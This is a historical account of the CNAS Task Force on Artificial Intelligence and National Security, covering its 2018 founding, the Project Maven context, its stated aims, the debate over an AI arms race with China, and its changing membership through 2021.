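# The CNAS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security: Founding, Members and Work, 2018–2023

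## Why did CNAS set up a task force on AI in 2018?

The CNAS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security was a private advisory group that studied how the United States should respond to the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on its security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense and foreign policy think tank, launched the group on March 15, 2018. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. Paul Scharre, who ran CNAS's technology program, was its executive director. The group operated until 2023, according to the dates on CNAS's summary web page, *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*.

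Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. It calls itself independent and nonpartisan, as in its *Center for a New American Security Names New Chief Executive Officer* (2013). Federal News Network's *After Navy role, Work to head CNAS think tank* (2013) placed it nearer to the Democrats, mentioning its "close ties to the Obama administration." CNAS's people move in and out of government. Flournoy had been under secretary of defense for policy, and Robert Work went from the Navy Department to CNAS, then to the Pentagon, and then back to CNAS.

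Think tanks often set up task forces. Typically the think tank picks a question and invites prominent outsiders to discuss it, while its own staff do the research and most of the writing. Nobody in government has to act on the result. An official commission gets its mandate from a law or an executive order and usually has to report to whoever created it. Congress created one that same year, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Work served on it too. The Brookings Institution's *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020) lists him as the commission's vice chair.

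### Work's 2014 paper and Project Maven

Work became interested in AI through weapons. He spent 27 years in the Marine Corps, where he commanded an artillery battalion, and retired as a colonel. He then wrote about defense strategy at another think tank before becoming undersecretary of the Navy in 2009. He became chief executive of CNAS in April 2013, and in January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley, its director of studies, published a paper on robotic warfare.

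In *20YY*, Work and Brimley (2014) wrote that the United States was losing its decades-long lead in guided weapons and the sensor networks that direct them, as other states and armed groups acquired both. Crewed ships and aircraft, and their crews, were also becoming so expensive that American forces would probably shrink. Work and Brimley expected planners to make up the numbers with unmanned machines, which advances in computing would make cheaper and more autonomous. They wrote "20YY" to avoid an argument about which decade this change would happen in.

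Work and Brimley observed in the paper that AI was coming from companies that sold to consumers and other businesses, whereas stealth, satellites and guided missiles had come largely from government-directed research. This bears directly on the later task force, because if they were right, the Pentagon's next generation of weapons would depend on companies that had no particular need for the Pentagon.

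The Senate confirmed Work as deputy secretary of defense on April 30, 2014 (CNAS, 2014), and he took these ideas with him. In the foreword to a later report, CNAS called the paper the intellectual foundation of the "third offset strategy" that Work went on to promote. In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's strength elsewhere, as guided weapons made up for the larger Soviet army. The foreword is a tribute to Brimley, who died in January 2018, so it may overstate the paper's influence.

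Project Maven is firmer evidence of what Work wanted. On April 26, 2017, he signed its founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He wrote that the Department of Defense had taken only "tentative steps" with AI, and he set up a team that reported directly to him. The team would first work on drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. It would label footage, develop or buy software to identify objects in it, and fit that software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

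Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, said at a conference that summer that the software would look for 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He hoped that one analyst could eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that no one could sell the government a finished system, and that the only way to build one was "with commercial partners alongside us."

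### The Initiative and the summit of November 2017

By then, CNAS was building its own program. On July 17, 2017, it announced that Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon force planner, would run its work on technology (Urwitz, 2017, *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program*). One stated purpose of the program was to bring policy people and technologists together. Scharre had contributed to the 2014 paper, and at the Pentagon he had helped write the first policy on autonomous weapons.

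Eight days later CNAS started the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative, the research program that would include the task force. Urwitz (2017), in *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative*, named Scharre as its leader and promised articles, briefings and a large conference in the fall. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda* groups the initiative's questions under five headings: shifting power dynamics, the character of conflict, crisis stability, AI safety and prospects for cooperation. The questions range from whether AI could alter the nature of war itself to narrower ones, such as whether AI would give a state a reason to strike first in a crisis, how easily an opponent could fool a system with false images or corrupt the data it learns from, and whether countries that fear falling behind might cut corners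 on safety. None mentions the United States by name, and most are about what will happen rather than what Washington should do about it, whereas the task force took up the American side of the subject.

The conference took place on November 1, 2017, according to CNAS's event page, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017), and a Pentagon news report from that day, *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says* (Garamone, 2017). CNAS posted a transcript of the best-known session under the date November 13, which can be mistaken for the date of the conference. Moore gave the opening keynote. Several of the speakers later joined the task force.

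Moore had worked in universities and industry, and had some experience with government. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science*, he took a doctorate at Cambridge in 1991, joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 1993, and left in 2006 to found Google's engineering office in Pittsburgh. He rose to vice president at Google and returned to Carnegie Mellon as dean in August 2014. His research group, the Auton Lab, worked with public agencies, and his research included a method for detecting a biological attack early from sales of over-the-counter medicines. In November 2016, he told a Senate subcommittee that the country should be preparing a million high school students for the AI industry, according to Spice (2016) in *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors*.

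The two future chairs had complementary experience. Work knew how the Pentagon makes decisions and purchases, while Moore had trained, hired and managed the kind of engineers it wanted.

### China's plan and Silicon Valley's doubts

On July 20, 2017, five days before CNAS announced the Initiative, China's State Council published a national plan for AI. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and to be the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan probably did not prompt CNAS's research, because CNAS had already made AI a focus of Scharre's program on July 17 and did not mention the plan when it announced the Initiative.

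The Chinese plan changed the discussion of AI. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and chair of a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, discussed it at length with Scharre at the November summit. In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he put the Chinese goals more starkly than the plan does, saying that China aimed to catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate by 2030. He complained that the United States had no national strategy. His own forecast was milder, as he assumed that the American lead would last about five years, after which the two countries might be roughly level.

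At the event, which Work attended, an audience member asked Schmidt what the right relationship was between technology companies and the military. Schmidt said there was "a general concern in the tech community" that the military-industrial complex would use its products "to kill people incorrectly," and he traced the feeling to the Vietnam War. He guessed that new companies, more sympathetic to the military's mission, would fill the gap.

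Four months later, on March 6, 2018, Conger and Cameron revealed in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published on the technology site Gizmodo, that Google was supplying Project Maven with software for recognizing objects in drone footage. Some Google employees were outraged when they found out, and others thought the contract raised serious ethical questions. Google described the work as a pilot project on unclassified data, for "non-offensive uses only," with people reviewing whatever the software flagged. Vanian (2018) reported in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* that a spokesperson confirmed the partnership to Fortune the same day. Conger and Cameron drew on CNAS for background, quoting Schmidt's remark from the summit and the writing of Gregory Allen, a CNAS fellow who had studied Maven.

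CNAS had planned the task force before the Gizmodo story appeared, nine days before the launch, so the story was not the cause. CNAS (2018) had announced on January 9 that Work, who had returned as a senior fellow the previous September, would become its senior counselor for defense and lead an "Artificial Intelligence Task Force." In February Scharre interviewed Moore for CNAS's *What's Next for Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). The Google employees' anger connected the launch to current news. The underlying problem was that the Pentagon needed companies whose staff might refuse to work for it, as Schmidt had described at a CNAS event.

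### March 15, 2018

The New York Times presented the launch as an attempt to bring the Pentagon and Silicon Valley together. In *Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley's Help on A.I.*, Metz (2018) wrote that the Defense Department clearly needed the biggest technology companies, and that the question was whether their employees "are willing to cooperate." He wrote that the task force would explore how the government should adopt AI and work better with those companies. He described Work as "teaming up" with CNAS, although Work had once run the think tank and had returned to it six months earlier.

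In its press release, CNAS (2018) framed the matter more broadly and mentioned neither Silicon Valley nor Project Maven. It promised a group of business leaders, former officials and academics who would take on "the challenges of the AI revolution." In the release, Work spoke of new industrial and military revolutions, and Moore spoke of systems that leave the final decision to a human. AIwire (2018) noted that another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had published a report on "machine intelligence" earlier that month.

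Work, Scharre and Amir Husain briefed reporters that morning. Moore could not attend. Husain had founded SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas, that had sponsored the November summit and was doing work for the Air Force. He was a member of the task force, and Scharre also thanked him as a partner in it. Neither the release nor the transcript indicates whether the partnership involved money.

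In the briefing, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript* (2018), Scharre gave the plainest reason for the new group. He said people were working out what AI would mean for medicine, transportation and finance, but there was "less of a conversation" about national security, where he expected changes just as large. He then outlined the group's aims, from keeping the American lead in research to countering malicious uses of AI. He also told reporters that CNAS had started the Initiative "about a year ago," though it was under eight months old.

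Work talked more about competition. He said that the task force would not treat AI as an arms race with China, but in the same answer he called China the "pacing competitor," the rival the United States should measure itself against. A reporter asked whether he agreed with the head of the Pentagon's research agency that America was still ahead. Work replied that he would never approach a competition that way and would rather assume that the two countries were even. Later Work, the architect of the third offset, recalled how China had set out in the 1990s to cancel American military advantages through technology, and added, "this is what it feels like to be offset."

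A reporter asked the first question from the floor, which was the one in the Times, about how the Pentagon could get Silicon Valley to work with it. The reporter's concerns included intellectual property, and the panel's answers were practical. Work hoped for a national AI agency that would sort out such problems. Husain complained about slow purchasing and security clearances, and said he had told a senior NATO official that a five-to-seven-year buying cycle was hopeless in a field with "a revolution every 60 days." He conceded that "not everybody wants to work with the DOD," and concluded that the department should make the process easier for those who did. Nobody mentioned Google, and nobody on the panel addressed its employees' objection, which was about what the software was for. Work had founded the program in dispute, so he was badly placed to treat that objection as an open question.

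Work acknowledged that a think tank could do little alone. He compared AI to the Space Race, and a reporter from Congressional Quarterly asked what a response on that scale would take. Work answered that it had to start in the White House, perhaps with a commission appointed by the president, and needed allies in Congress and the Pentagon. The reporter pointed out that after more than a year the White House had not even nominated a science adviser. Work agreed that this was a problem and hoped the administration would do better in its second year.

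By June Google had announced that it was pulling out of Project Maven. According to the Center for Public Integrity, this defeat left the Pentagon struggling for a plan to win over Silicon Valley. That month, in the foreword to a CNAS primer on AI (2018), Work gave a different explanation for the task force, writing that it grew out of a wish to debate "the acceptable boundaries" of AI in security.

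## What was the task force asked to do?

In the launch press release, CNAS gave the task force a one-sentence mandate to examine how the United States should respond to the national security challenges of AI. Robert Work named cybersecurity, surveillance, disinformation and defense as areas where those challenges would arise, and said the group would "help frame the policy issues." This description could cover almost any question about AI and government. At the press briefing the same morning, Scharre listed five more specific aims.

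### Scharre's five aims

Scharre started with research. Other countries had made it clear that they meant to dominate AI, and he thought it critical that the United States stay a leader in research and a hub for innovation. He mentioned science and engineering education as one policy that would matter, but named no others.

He then said federal agencies needed contracts, tools and staff that would let them use the AI American companies were already producing.

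Scharre's examples of malicious use had already happened. Russia was using automated Twitter accounts to spread disinformation, and the Islamic State had put explosives on small handmade drones in Iraq and Syria. Both used simple technology, and Scharre worried about what such actors would do once more capable systems were cheap and widespread.

He added that the government's own security uses of AI had to be "safe, responsible, robust, and transparent." For the military, that meant obeying the laws of armed conflict, and for homeland security, respecting American law and values on privacy.

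Finally, he wanted the task force to think about how the country would stay competitive as AI changed the economy and the nature of work. This was his broadest aim and the furthest from defense, and he gave no example of what the task force might recommend.

### The report on malicious uses

Some of the work on malicious uses was already done. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came out in February 2018 and grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier. Two of its 26 authors, Scharre and Gregory Allen, were from CNAS. At the briefing, Work recommended the "excellent report", which he said CNAS had just published, and Scharre added that many other institutions had helped write it.

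Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Much of their argument is that AI reduces the labor an attack requires. A criminal who wants to trick people into giving up passwords can either send a crude email to millions or research a few victims and write each of them something convincing. Software that does the research and writing lets the criminal send convincing emails to many more victims, and lets more people carry out such attacks. They applied similar reasoning to physical attacks, such as those using drones, and to political ones, such as propaganda that a government tailors to each reader. They also expected attacks that would be impractical for people to carry out unaided, such as those using swarms of thousands of tiny drones.

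They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers let the risk of misuse influence what they study. They also wanted the field to borrow practices from computer security and to consider assessing some research for danger before publication. The authors disagreed on some points and left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. They excluded mass unemployment and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competitors, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent," while Scharre's list for the task force was broad enough to include both.

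### Four topics in June

By June the list was shorter. In his preface to that month's primer, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Work named four topics for the task force: American leadership in research, the federal government's use of AI, safe and responsible use in national security, and malicious uses. His wording is close to Scharre's, but he omitted staying competitive through economic change. The March 28 description of a podcast, CNAS's *The US Pursuit of Competitive Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), had still said the group would discuss "societal, economic, and security implications."

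Work did not explain the omission, which may not have been deliberate. He introduced the four topics with the phrase "such topics as," which leaves room for others, and elsewhere in the preface he mentioned the fear that machines will take people's jobs. His opening remarks in March had also left out the changing job market. The shorter list was closer to what a group of this kind could handle.

### A national AI agency

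Work's most concrete idea was a new federal agency that would be to AI what NASA had been to the Space Race. At the start of the briefing, he raised it as a question for the task force to discuss. A few minutes later he said, "I believe we should have a national A.I. agency," and proposed that it combine the strengths of the Pentagon's laboratories and the technology industry, for medicine and finance as well as defense.

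Husain said the space program had taken 3 to 4.5 percent of the federal budget for about a decade, whereas the US government was spending roughly $1.2 billion a year on AI. He compared this with $150 billion for China, but he gave that number once as a figure for 2030 and once as current annual spending, so the comparison with China is unreliable.

A moon program directed by government is a poor model for AI because industry was driving the technology, as Work himself had observed in 2014. He also doubted that the United States could ever build a two-decade lead in a technology so widely available. By mid-April he had softened his position. In an interview that CNAS posted as *Making the Case for an 'Artificial Intelligence Agency'* (2018), he said he was "not certain that an agency is necessary," only that a national response was.

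Work wanted a center of excellence inside the Pentagon, a central team that would lend its expertise to the rest of the department. His proposal had grown by September 2020, when, according to Breaking Defense's *'We May Be Losing The Race' For AI With China* (2020), he called for about $7 billion a year for military AI and a much stronger Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had created in 2018. His model was Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had set strict technical standards for the Navy's nuclear ships and crews. Work admitted that all of the services would fight the proposal.

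### Data, purchasing and foreign students

Husain thought China's biggest advantage was data. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, needs a lot of it, and China could put up five million cameras and analyze the footage without much concern for privacy. He wanted the United States government to pay for other, equally valuable collections of data that would be compatible with American values, rather than copy China's approach.

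Husain suggested that spreading smart machines among allies might be a good thing, even though "proliferation" is a bad word in military policy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he said, Washington refused to sell Predator drones to several allies, who bought Chinese ones instead. Chinese engineers could then learn from how those drones performed all over the world.

One of his complaints about purchasing was that the rules for certifying military systems treated a machine and all its software as a single item to pass or fail. He ran a company that sold AI to the Air Force, so he knew the problem well and stood to gain from a solution.

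Husain, who had come to the United States as a foreign student, spoke most personally about immigration. A reporter cited an admiral's testimony that students from China and elsewhere were learning American methods and taking them home, and asked whether universities should restrict what they share. Husain said no, because undergraduate courses do not have to include classified material and the greater danger was that talented people would stop coming. He blamed visa rules that kept spouses away and a public climate that looked hostile from abroad. If he was right, Scharre's aim of keeping the lead in research depended partly on immigration policy, which no defense agency controls.

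### Who makes the final decision

In the press release for the launch, Moore said that AI systems should empower people rather than replace them, in a way that "keeps ultimate decision authority with the human."

Work was more guarded than Moore. He told reporters that the United States was "intent on trying to keep humans in the loop" for now, and later that a democracy would try to keep them "in the loop or on the loop." A person in the loop has to approve each action, while a person on the loop supervises the machine and can step in. Work's position was looser than Moore's because the second arrangement allows a weapon to fire before anyone has approved it. He also thought authoritarian governments might remove people altogether, and recalled that the Soviet Union had planned to fully automate its system for finding and striking targets. Scharre was troubled that Chinese officials, unlike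 American ones, had not publicly committed to using autonomous weapons responsibly.

Nobody at the briefing answered the question of what would happen to the principle if a rival abandoned it. Work had asked it himself while he was deputy secretary of defense. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre quoted him asking "how would we respond?" if competitors "go to Terminators" and their machines make faster decisions, even bad ones.

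### Was it an arms race?

Much of what Work said makes his denial of an arms race with China hard to believe. In an interview for the New York Times story on the launch, which WRAL TechWire (2018) reprinted, he called the situation "a Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that set off the Space Race. He had used the phrase the previous November, when Cohen (2017) reported it for CNN under the headline *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*. At the briefing, he wanted Americans to tell themselves they were in "a tough race." Near the end, while explaining that China would offset American strengths unless the United States responded "more aggressively," he broke off to repeat that this was not about an arms race.

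Others around him were less careful about the term. Husain brought up a speech in which Vladimir Putin had shown animations of nuclear weapons aimed at Florida, and said there had to be a response. In September 2018 Michael Horowitz, the task force's research director, opened CNAS's article *The Algorithms of August* with "An artificial intelligence arms race is coming." But he expected many overlapping races among many countries rather than a face-off between the United States and China, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

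Work explained the threat largely in economic terms. After calling China the "pacing competitor," he said that economic competitiveness would be the "wellspring" of the U.S. ability to compete, and he cited President Eisenhower's view that the economy has to come first. C4ISRNET (2018) took him to mean that the contest was more about economic competitiveness than weapons. His proposals fit that reading, since he asked for an agency, more programmers and better cooperation with industry, but not for any particular weapon.

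Scharre later gave the denial a firmer basis in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He used a standard political science definition, in which rival countries are in an arms race only if their military spending grows abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year rather than the usual 4 or 5. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget, which is far too little to qualify.

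But Scharre did not think this made the competition safe. Countries that believe they are in a race may field systems before testing them properly. His example was the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. CNAS had made a similar point at the launch. PYMNTS's *Washington Finally Takes AI Seriously* quoted its warning that an arms race without concern for safety "would be harmful to everyone."

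So Work was right about arms, at least as measured by spending, but less convincing about the race. His advice to assume a close race, whatever the evidence, encouraged the state of mind that Scharre thought could lead to accidents. None of the five aims involved talks or agreements with China that might have reduced the pressure, although CNAS's wider Initiative did study cooperation.

### What safety meant

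The task force's leaders saw safety mostly as a matter of unreliable machines. This became clear when Daniel Cebul of Defense News asked how much control people would really have over AI, citing Eric Schmidt's remark at the Munich Security Conference that the world was one or two decades away from an AI "movie death scenario."

Scharre answered by describing the faults of existing systems. He said they could be brittle, failing suddenly in conditions their designers did not plan for. They could also learn the wrong thing or pick up biases, and an opponent could fool some of them with false data. If airport screeners used image recognition to check baggage, he said, the government would have to build in safeguards against people deliberately deceiving the system. These points were sensible, but he did not say whether he thought Schmidt's timeline was plausible, or whether people might one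 day lose control of much more capable AI.

Schmidt was dismissive of such scenarios. According to Cebul's report for Defense News (2018), Schmidt said that people should worry about them "in a while" and that humans would remain in charge of AI "for the rest of time." He also said the technology made too many errors for life-critical decisions, which was close to Scharre's point.

Work treated the larger fear as a matter of public opinion. In his June preface, he traced it to films, from *Metropolis* to *The Terminator*, and said the task force would look for a balance between pessimistic and optimistic views of AI. Brundage and colleagues had gone a little further in February, noting that most AI researchers in one survey thought machines would probably outperform people at every task surveyed within 50 years. But they left the consequences largely outside their report. They returned briefly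 to very capable systems in their conclusion, where their main concern was that someone would deliberately give one dangerous goals.

Schmidt later changed his tone. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that once AI could improve itself, "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug."

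## Who sat on it, and how did the membership change?

At its launch the task force had 14 members in addition to its two chairs and two directors. Scharre told reporters that CNAS had "intentionally aimed for a really diverse set of members." According to the affiliations CNAS published, seven came from companies or consultancies, six from universities and one from a nonprofit. None were serving officials. CNAS listed the former officials it had promised under the companies and universities where they now worked.

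### The 14 members in March 2018

Mehta's *CNAS Forms Task Force to Help Address AI-Related National Security Challenges* lists the members' job titles at the time. CNAS's biographies show why it would have wanted most of them. The details for the other four come from BAE Systems (2019), Carnegie Council's *Mary "Missy" Cummings*, Princeton University's *Edward W. Felten* and WestExec Advisors' *Michèle Flournoy* (2019).

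| Member | Affiliation in March 2018 | Relevant experience | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Akers | Cisco Systems, chief technology officer for security research and government | Advised the Defense Department and intelligence agencies for more than 15 years | CNAS |
| Tom Arseneault | BAE Systems, Inc., chief operating officer | Ran operations and strategy at the American arm of a British defense company | BAE Systems |
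| Missy Cummings | Duke University, professor | One of the Navy's first female fighter pilots; studies how people work with autonomous machines | Carnegie Council |
| Ed Felten | Princeton University, professor | Deputy US chief technology officer, 2015–2017; works on computer security and privacy | Princeton University |
| Kathleen Fisher | Tufts University, chair of computer science | Managed research programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | CNAS |
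| Michèle Flournoy | WestExec Advisors, co-founder | Under secretary of defense for policy, 2009–2012 | WestExec Advisors |
| Chris Heinz | PNC Bank, senior vice president | Spent 20 years in private equity and venture capital, including defense investments | CNAS |
| Amir Husain | SparkCognition, founder and chief executive | Inventor with 22 US patents; wrote a book on the future of AI | CNAS |
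| Tim Hwang | Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, director | Led Google's public policy work on AI | CNAS |
| Jamil Jaffer | George Mason University, adjunct professor of law | Worked in the Justice Department, the White House and Congress | CNAS |
| Terah Lyons | Partnership on AI, executive director | Handled AI policy in the Obama White House | CNAS |
| Lynne Parker | University of Tennessee, professor | Robotics researcher; ran a computing division at the National Science Foundation | CNAS |
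| Todd Rosenblum | National Security Outcomes, president | Held senior posts in the Defense and Homeland Security departments; former CIA analyst | CNAS |
| Shivon Zilis | Neuralink, project director, and OpenAI, adviser | Made more than 20 investments in machine intelligence at Bloomberg Beta | CNAS |

More members had government experience than their affiliations suggest. Half the members had held civilian government posts: Felten, Fisher, Flournoy, Jaffer, Lyons, Parker and Rosenblum. Cummings had been a naval officer for 11 years. Felten and Lyons had worked on technology policy in President Obama's White House, and Flournoy had been one of Obama's senior defense officials. Jaffer had served under George W. Bush.

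Several members had ties that their listed affiliations did not show. Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS, still sat on its board a year after the launch, according to WestExec Advisors. Heinz had joined CNAS's Board of Advisors in December 2017, three months before the task force began. Richard Fontaine, the think tank's president, said then that Heinz's background in finance and technology investing would bring a "critical real-world perspective," CNAS reported. The launch list gives only George Mason University as Jaffer's affiliation, but a later CNAS biography also lists him as a vice president of IronNet, a cybersecurity company founded by a former director of the National Security Agency.

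The launch list included nobody from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple or Facebook, despite the talk of bringing Silicon Valley and the Pentagon together. Moore and Hwang had both previously worked for Google. The companies' other connection was through Lyons, who worked for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that all five had helped to found, along with OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others. Cisco was the only large Silicon Valley company with its own member, Akers, who already spent much of his time on government work.

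### The directors and the research team

Judging by their titles, Scharre managed the group as executive director and Michael Horowitz oversaw its studies as research director. Horowitz had posts at both CNAS and the University of Pennsylvania. Neither man counted as a member.

Three CNAS researchers, Gregory Allen, Elsa Kania and Brendan McCord, supported the task force. At the press briefing, Scharre recommended Kania's report on how the Chinese military thinks about AI. Judging by their biographies, none of the 14 members was mainly a China specialist, although Rosenblum wrote about security in Asia, so Kania's knowledge filled a gap.

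Allen was the first of the three to leave. In September 2019 he became chief of strategy and communications at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. CNAS announced the appointment in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (2019) and said he had made a "significant contribution" to its research on the subject.

### Moore goes to Google

The leadership began to change within six months of the launch. On September 10, 2018, Greene announced in *Google Cloud AI* (2018) that Moore would advise Google Cloud, the company's business computing division, until the end of the year and then take charge of its AI work. Moore was to step down as dean in November, when his term ended (Spice, 2018, *Mitchell Named CMU’s Interim Dean of School of Computer Science*).

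Moore's appointment at Google was awkward for the task force, at least on paper. Three months after Google withdrew from Work's Project Maven, his co-chair was going to run AI for a large part of the company. The appointment could also have been useful, since Moore would know from the inside what Google's engineers were willing to do. In her announcement, Greene mentioned the company's new AI principles but not defense work or the task force.

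It is unclear when Moore stopped being co-chair. CNAS updated his biography on its web page for the launch to say that he "will become" head of AI at Google Cloud, which is weak evidence that he was still co-chair in the autumn of 2018. Three years later, when CNAS (2021) announced a new co-chair, it did not mention Moore or say how long his seat had been empty. In the meantime, Work and Moore both also served on the official commission on AI, NSCAI.

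### Three new members, date unknown

Three people with close connections to government joined the task force some time after its launch. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, named them in an undated notice as Jim Carlini, Sarah Sewall and Josh Sullivan. Carlini was chief technology officer of Leidos, a defense contractor. Sewall led policy at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in young companies for the US intelligence agencies. Sullivan was a senior vice president of Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does much of its work for the government.

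They joined before August 2021, when CNAS next published a full list, and probably before February of that year. MeriTalk still counted the Partnership on AI among the organizations represented, and Lyons left the Partnership on January 31, 2021, as *Leadership Transitions at the Partnership on AI* (Horvitz, 2020) had announced. The February estimate assumes that Lyons was the Partnership's representative until that date.

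MeriTalk also mentioned an unnamed representative of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. By August 2021 neither Amazon nor Carlini was on the list. Membership therefore changed more often than the two published lists show, and others may have joined and left between them.

### The reorganization of August 2021

On August 19, 2021, CNAS announced that Sewall would join Work as co-chair. Martijn Rasser became executive director. He also ran CNAS's technology program, as Scharre had in 2018, so whoever ran the program seems to have also been the task force's executive director. Scharre and Horowitz stayed on as ordinary members, and CNAS named no new research director. Margarita Konaev had joined Kania and McCord on the research team.

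Nine new members joined at the same time:

- Kapil Bakshi, an engineer at Cisco
- Miles Brundage, head of policy research at OpenAI
- Mung Chiang, dean of engineering at Purdue University and director of its center for technology diplomacy
- Charina Chou, who led Google's policy work on emerging technologies
- José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University
- Jennifer Hay, who ran national security programs at the AI company DataRobot
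- Dewey Murdick, director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University
- Lisa Porter, co-president of LogiQ
- Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general

CNAS described Shanahan as a graduate student at North Carolina State University, but his rare firsthand experience of the Pentagon's efforts to use AI better explains the choice. He had been the first director of both Project Maven's team and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to CNAS's *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, and had retired only the year before. Brundage was linked to the group's earlier work as the first-named author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

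With these additions the task force had 31 members, more than twice the original 14. Only seven of the original members remained: Felten, Fisher, Flournoy, Heinz, Hwang, Jaffer and Rosenblum. The other 24 were the nine newcomers, the two former directors and 13 people who had joined at some point since March 2018. Of those 13, only Sullivan has a known joining date.

CNAS's page for the task force no longer lists its members, which makes later changes hard to trace. CNAS's undated overview of the wider research program, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also lists Work and Sewall as co-chairs.

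### Why people left

Seven original members had left by August 2021: Akers, Arseneault, Cummings, Husain, Lyons, Parker and Zilis. Most of them had changed jobs or been promoted, but the accounts of their careers do not link these changes to the task force.

Parker went to the White House in 2018 and led its work on AI policy until 2022, according to CNAS's *Dr. Lynne E. Parker*. She was officially on loan from her university, according to NIST's *Lynne Parker Biography*. She probably left the task force because it would have been odd to advise the government from outside while making its policy, though her biographies do not mention this reason.

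Akers retired from Cisco in December 2018 and started a consultancy, according to UTSA's *Gregory Neal Akers*. In May 2019 BAE Systems promoted Arseneault to president of its American business, with wider responsibilities. Lyons left the Partnership on AI in early 2021. There is less information about Cummings and Zilis. Husain's absence is surprising because he was prominent at the launch. He kept some connection with Work, who at some point chaired SparkCognition's government business, according to UT Austin's *Amir Husain*.

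Some members stayed on the task force after changing jobs. Hwang moved from the Harvard-MIT initiative to CSET, and Heinz left PNC Bank, after which CNAS listed him as a member of its own Board of Advisors. Fisher's case is less clear. She left Tufts in 2021 to become deputy director of an office at DARPA, according to Tufts University's *Kathleen Fisher*, but CNAS still listed Tufts as her employer that August. If she had already moved, the task force included a serving Pentagon official.

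### Which organizations stayed and which kinds grew

Some organizations remained represented after their first representative left. Bakshi followed Akers as Cisco's representative, and Brundage followed Zilis as OpenAI's. Ron Keesing replaced Carlini as the representative of Leidos. Carnegie Mellon lost Moore, but the 2021 list includes Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist who taught there. BAE Systems, SparkCognition and the Partnership on AI no longer had representatives.

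The balance between industry and academia changed little as the task force grew. Seven of the 14 members in 2018 came from companies or consultancies, as did 14 of the 31 in 2021. Universities and their research centers had six members in 2018 and 13 in 2021. The other four members in 2021 were Scharre and Heinz, listed under CNAS, and two people from other nonprofits. The share of women fell, from six of the 14 original members to eight of the 31.

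The bigger change was that more large contractors and consulting firms were represented. At the launch, BAE Systems was the only large defense contractor, and the two consultancies, WestExec Advisors and National Security Outcomes, were the businesses of former officials. By 2021 Booz Allen had two members, while Leidos, Lockheed Martin, Deloitte and Boston Consulting Group had one each. These five firms supplied about a fifth of the membership. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies, also had a seat. Early knowledge of where AI policy was going had commercial value for firms that sell advice and technology to the government. These firms also knew the purchasing problems that Husain had complained about in 2018.

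By 2021 AI policy had become a profession of its own, and more of the members worked in it. In 2018 Hwang and Lyons had been the only members whose main job was AI policy. Now Hwang and Murdick were both at CSET, and OpenAI and Google had each sent a policy specialist. Jack Clark, whom CNAS listed under Stanford University, had recently co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Jessica Cussins Newman came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. These people had spent more time than most former defense officials studying how advanced AI might go wrong, a subject the task force's leaders had largely set aside in 2018.

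### Who was missing

Neither list included foreign experts. Everyone was listed under an American organization or, in Arseneault's case, the American subsidiary of a British one. That is understandable in a group formed to advise the United States, but a member from an allied government or research institute could have said whether the allies wanted the smart machines that Husain thought of sharing with them.

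Neither list included a civil liberties organization. Lyons came closest to representing one in 2018, because the ACLU was among the Partnership's founders, though technology companies heavily outnumbered it there. Among the individual members, Felten did have a background in civil liberties. He studied privacy, and Princeton University lists him as a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Still, one member with that background was little support for Scharre's aim of respecting privacy in domestic security.

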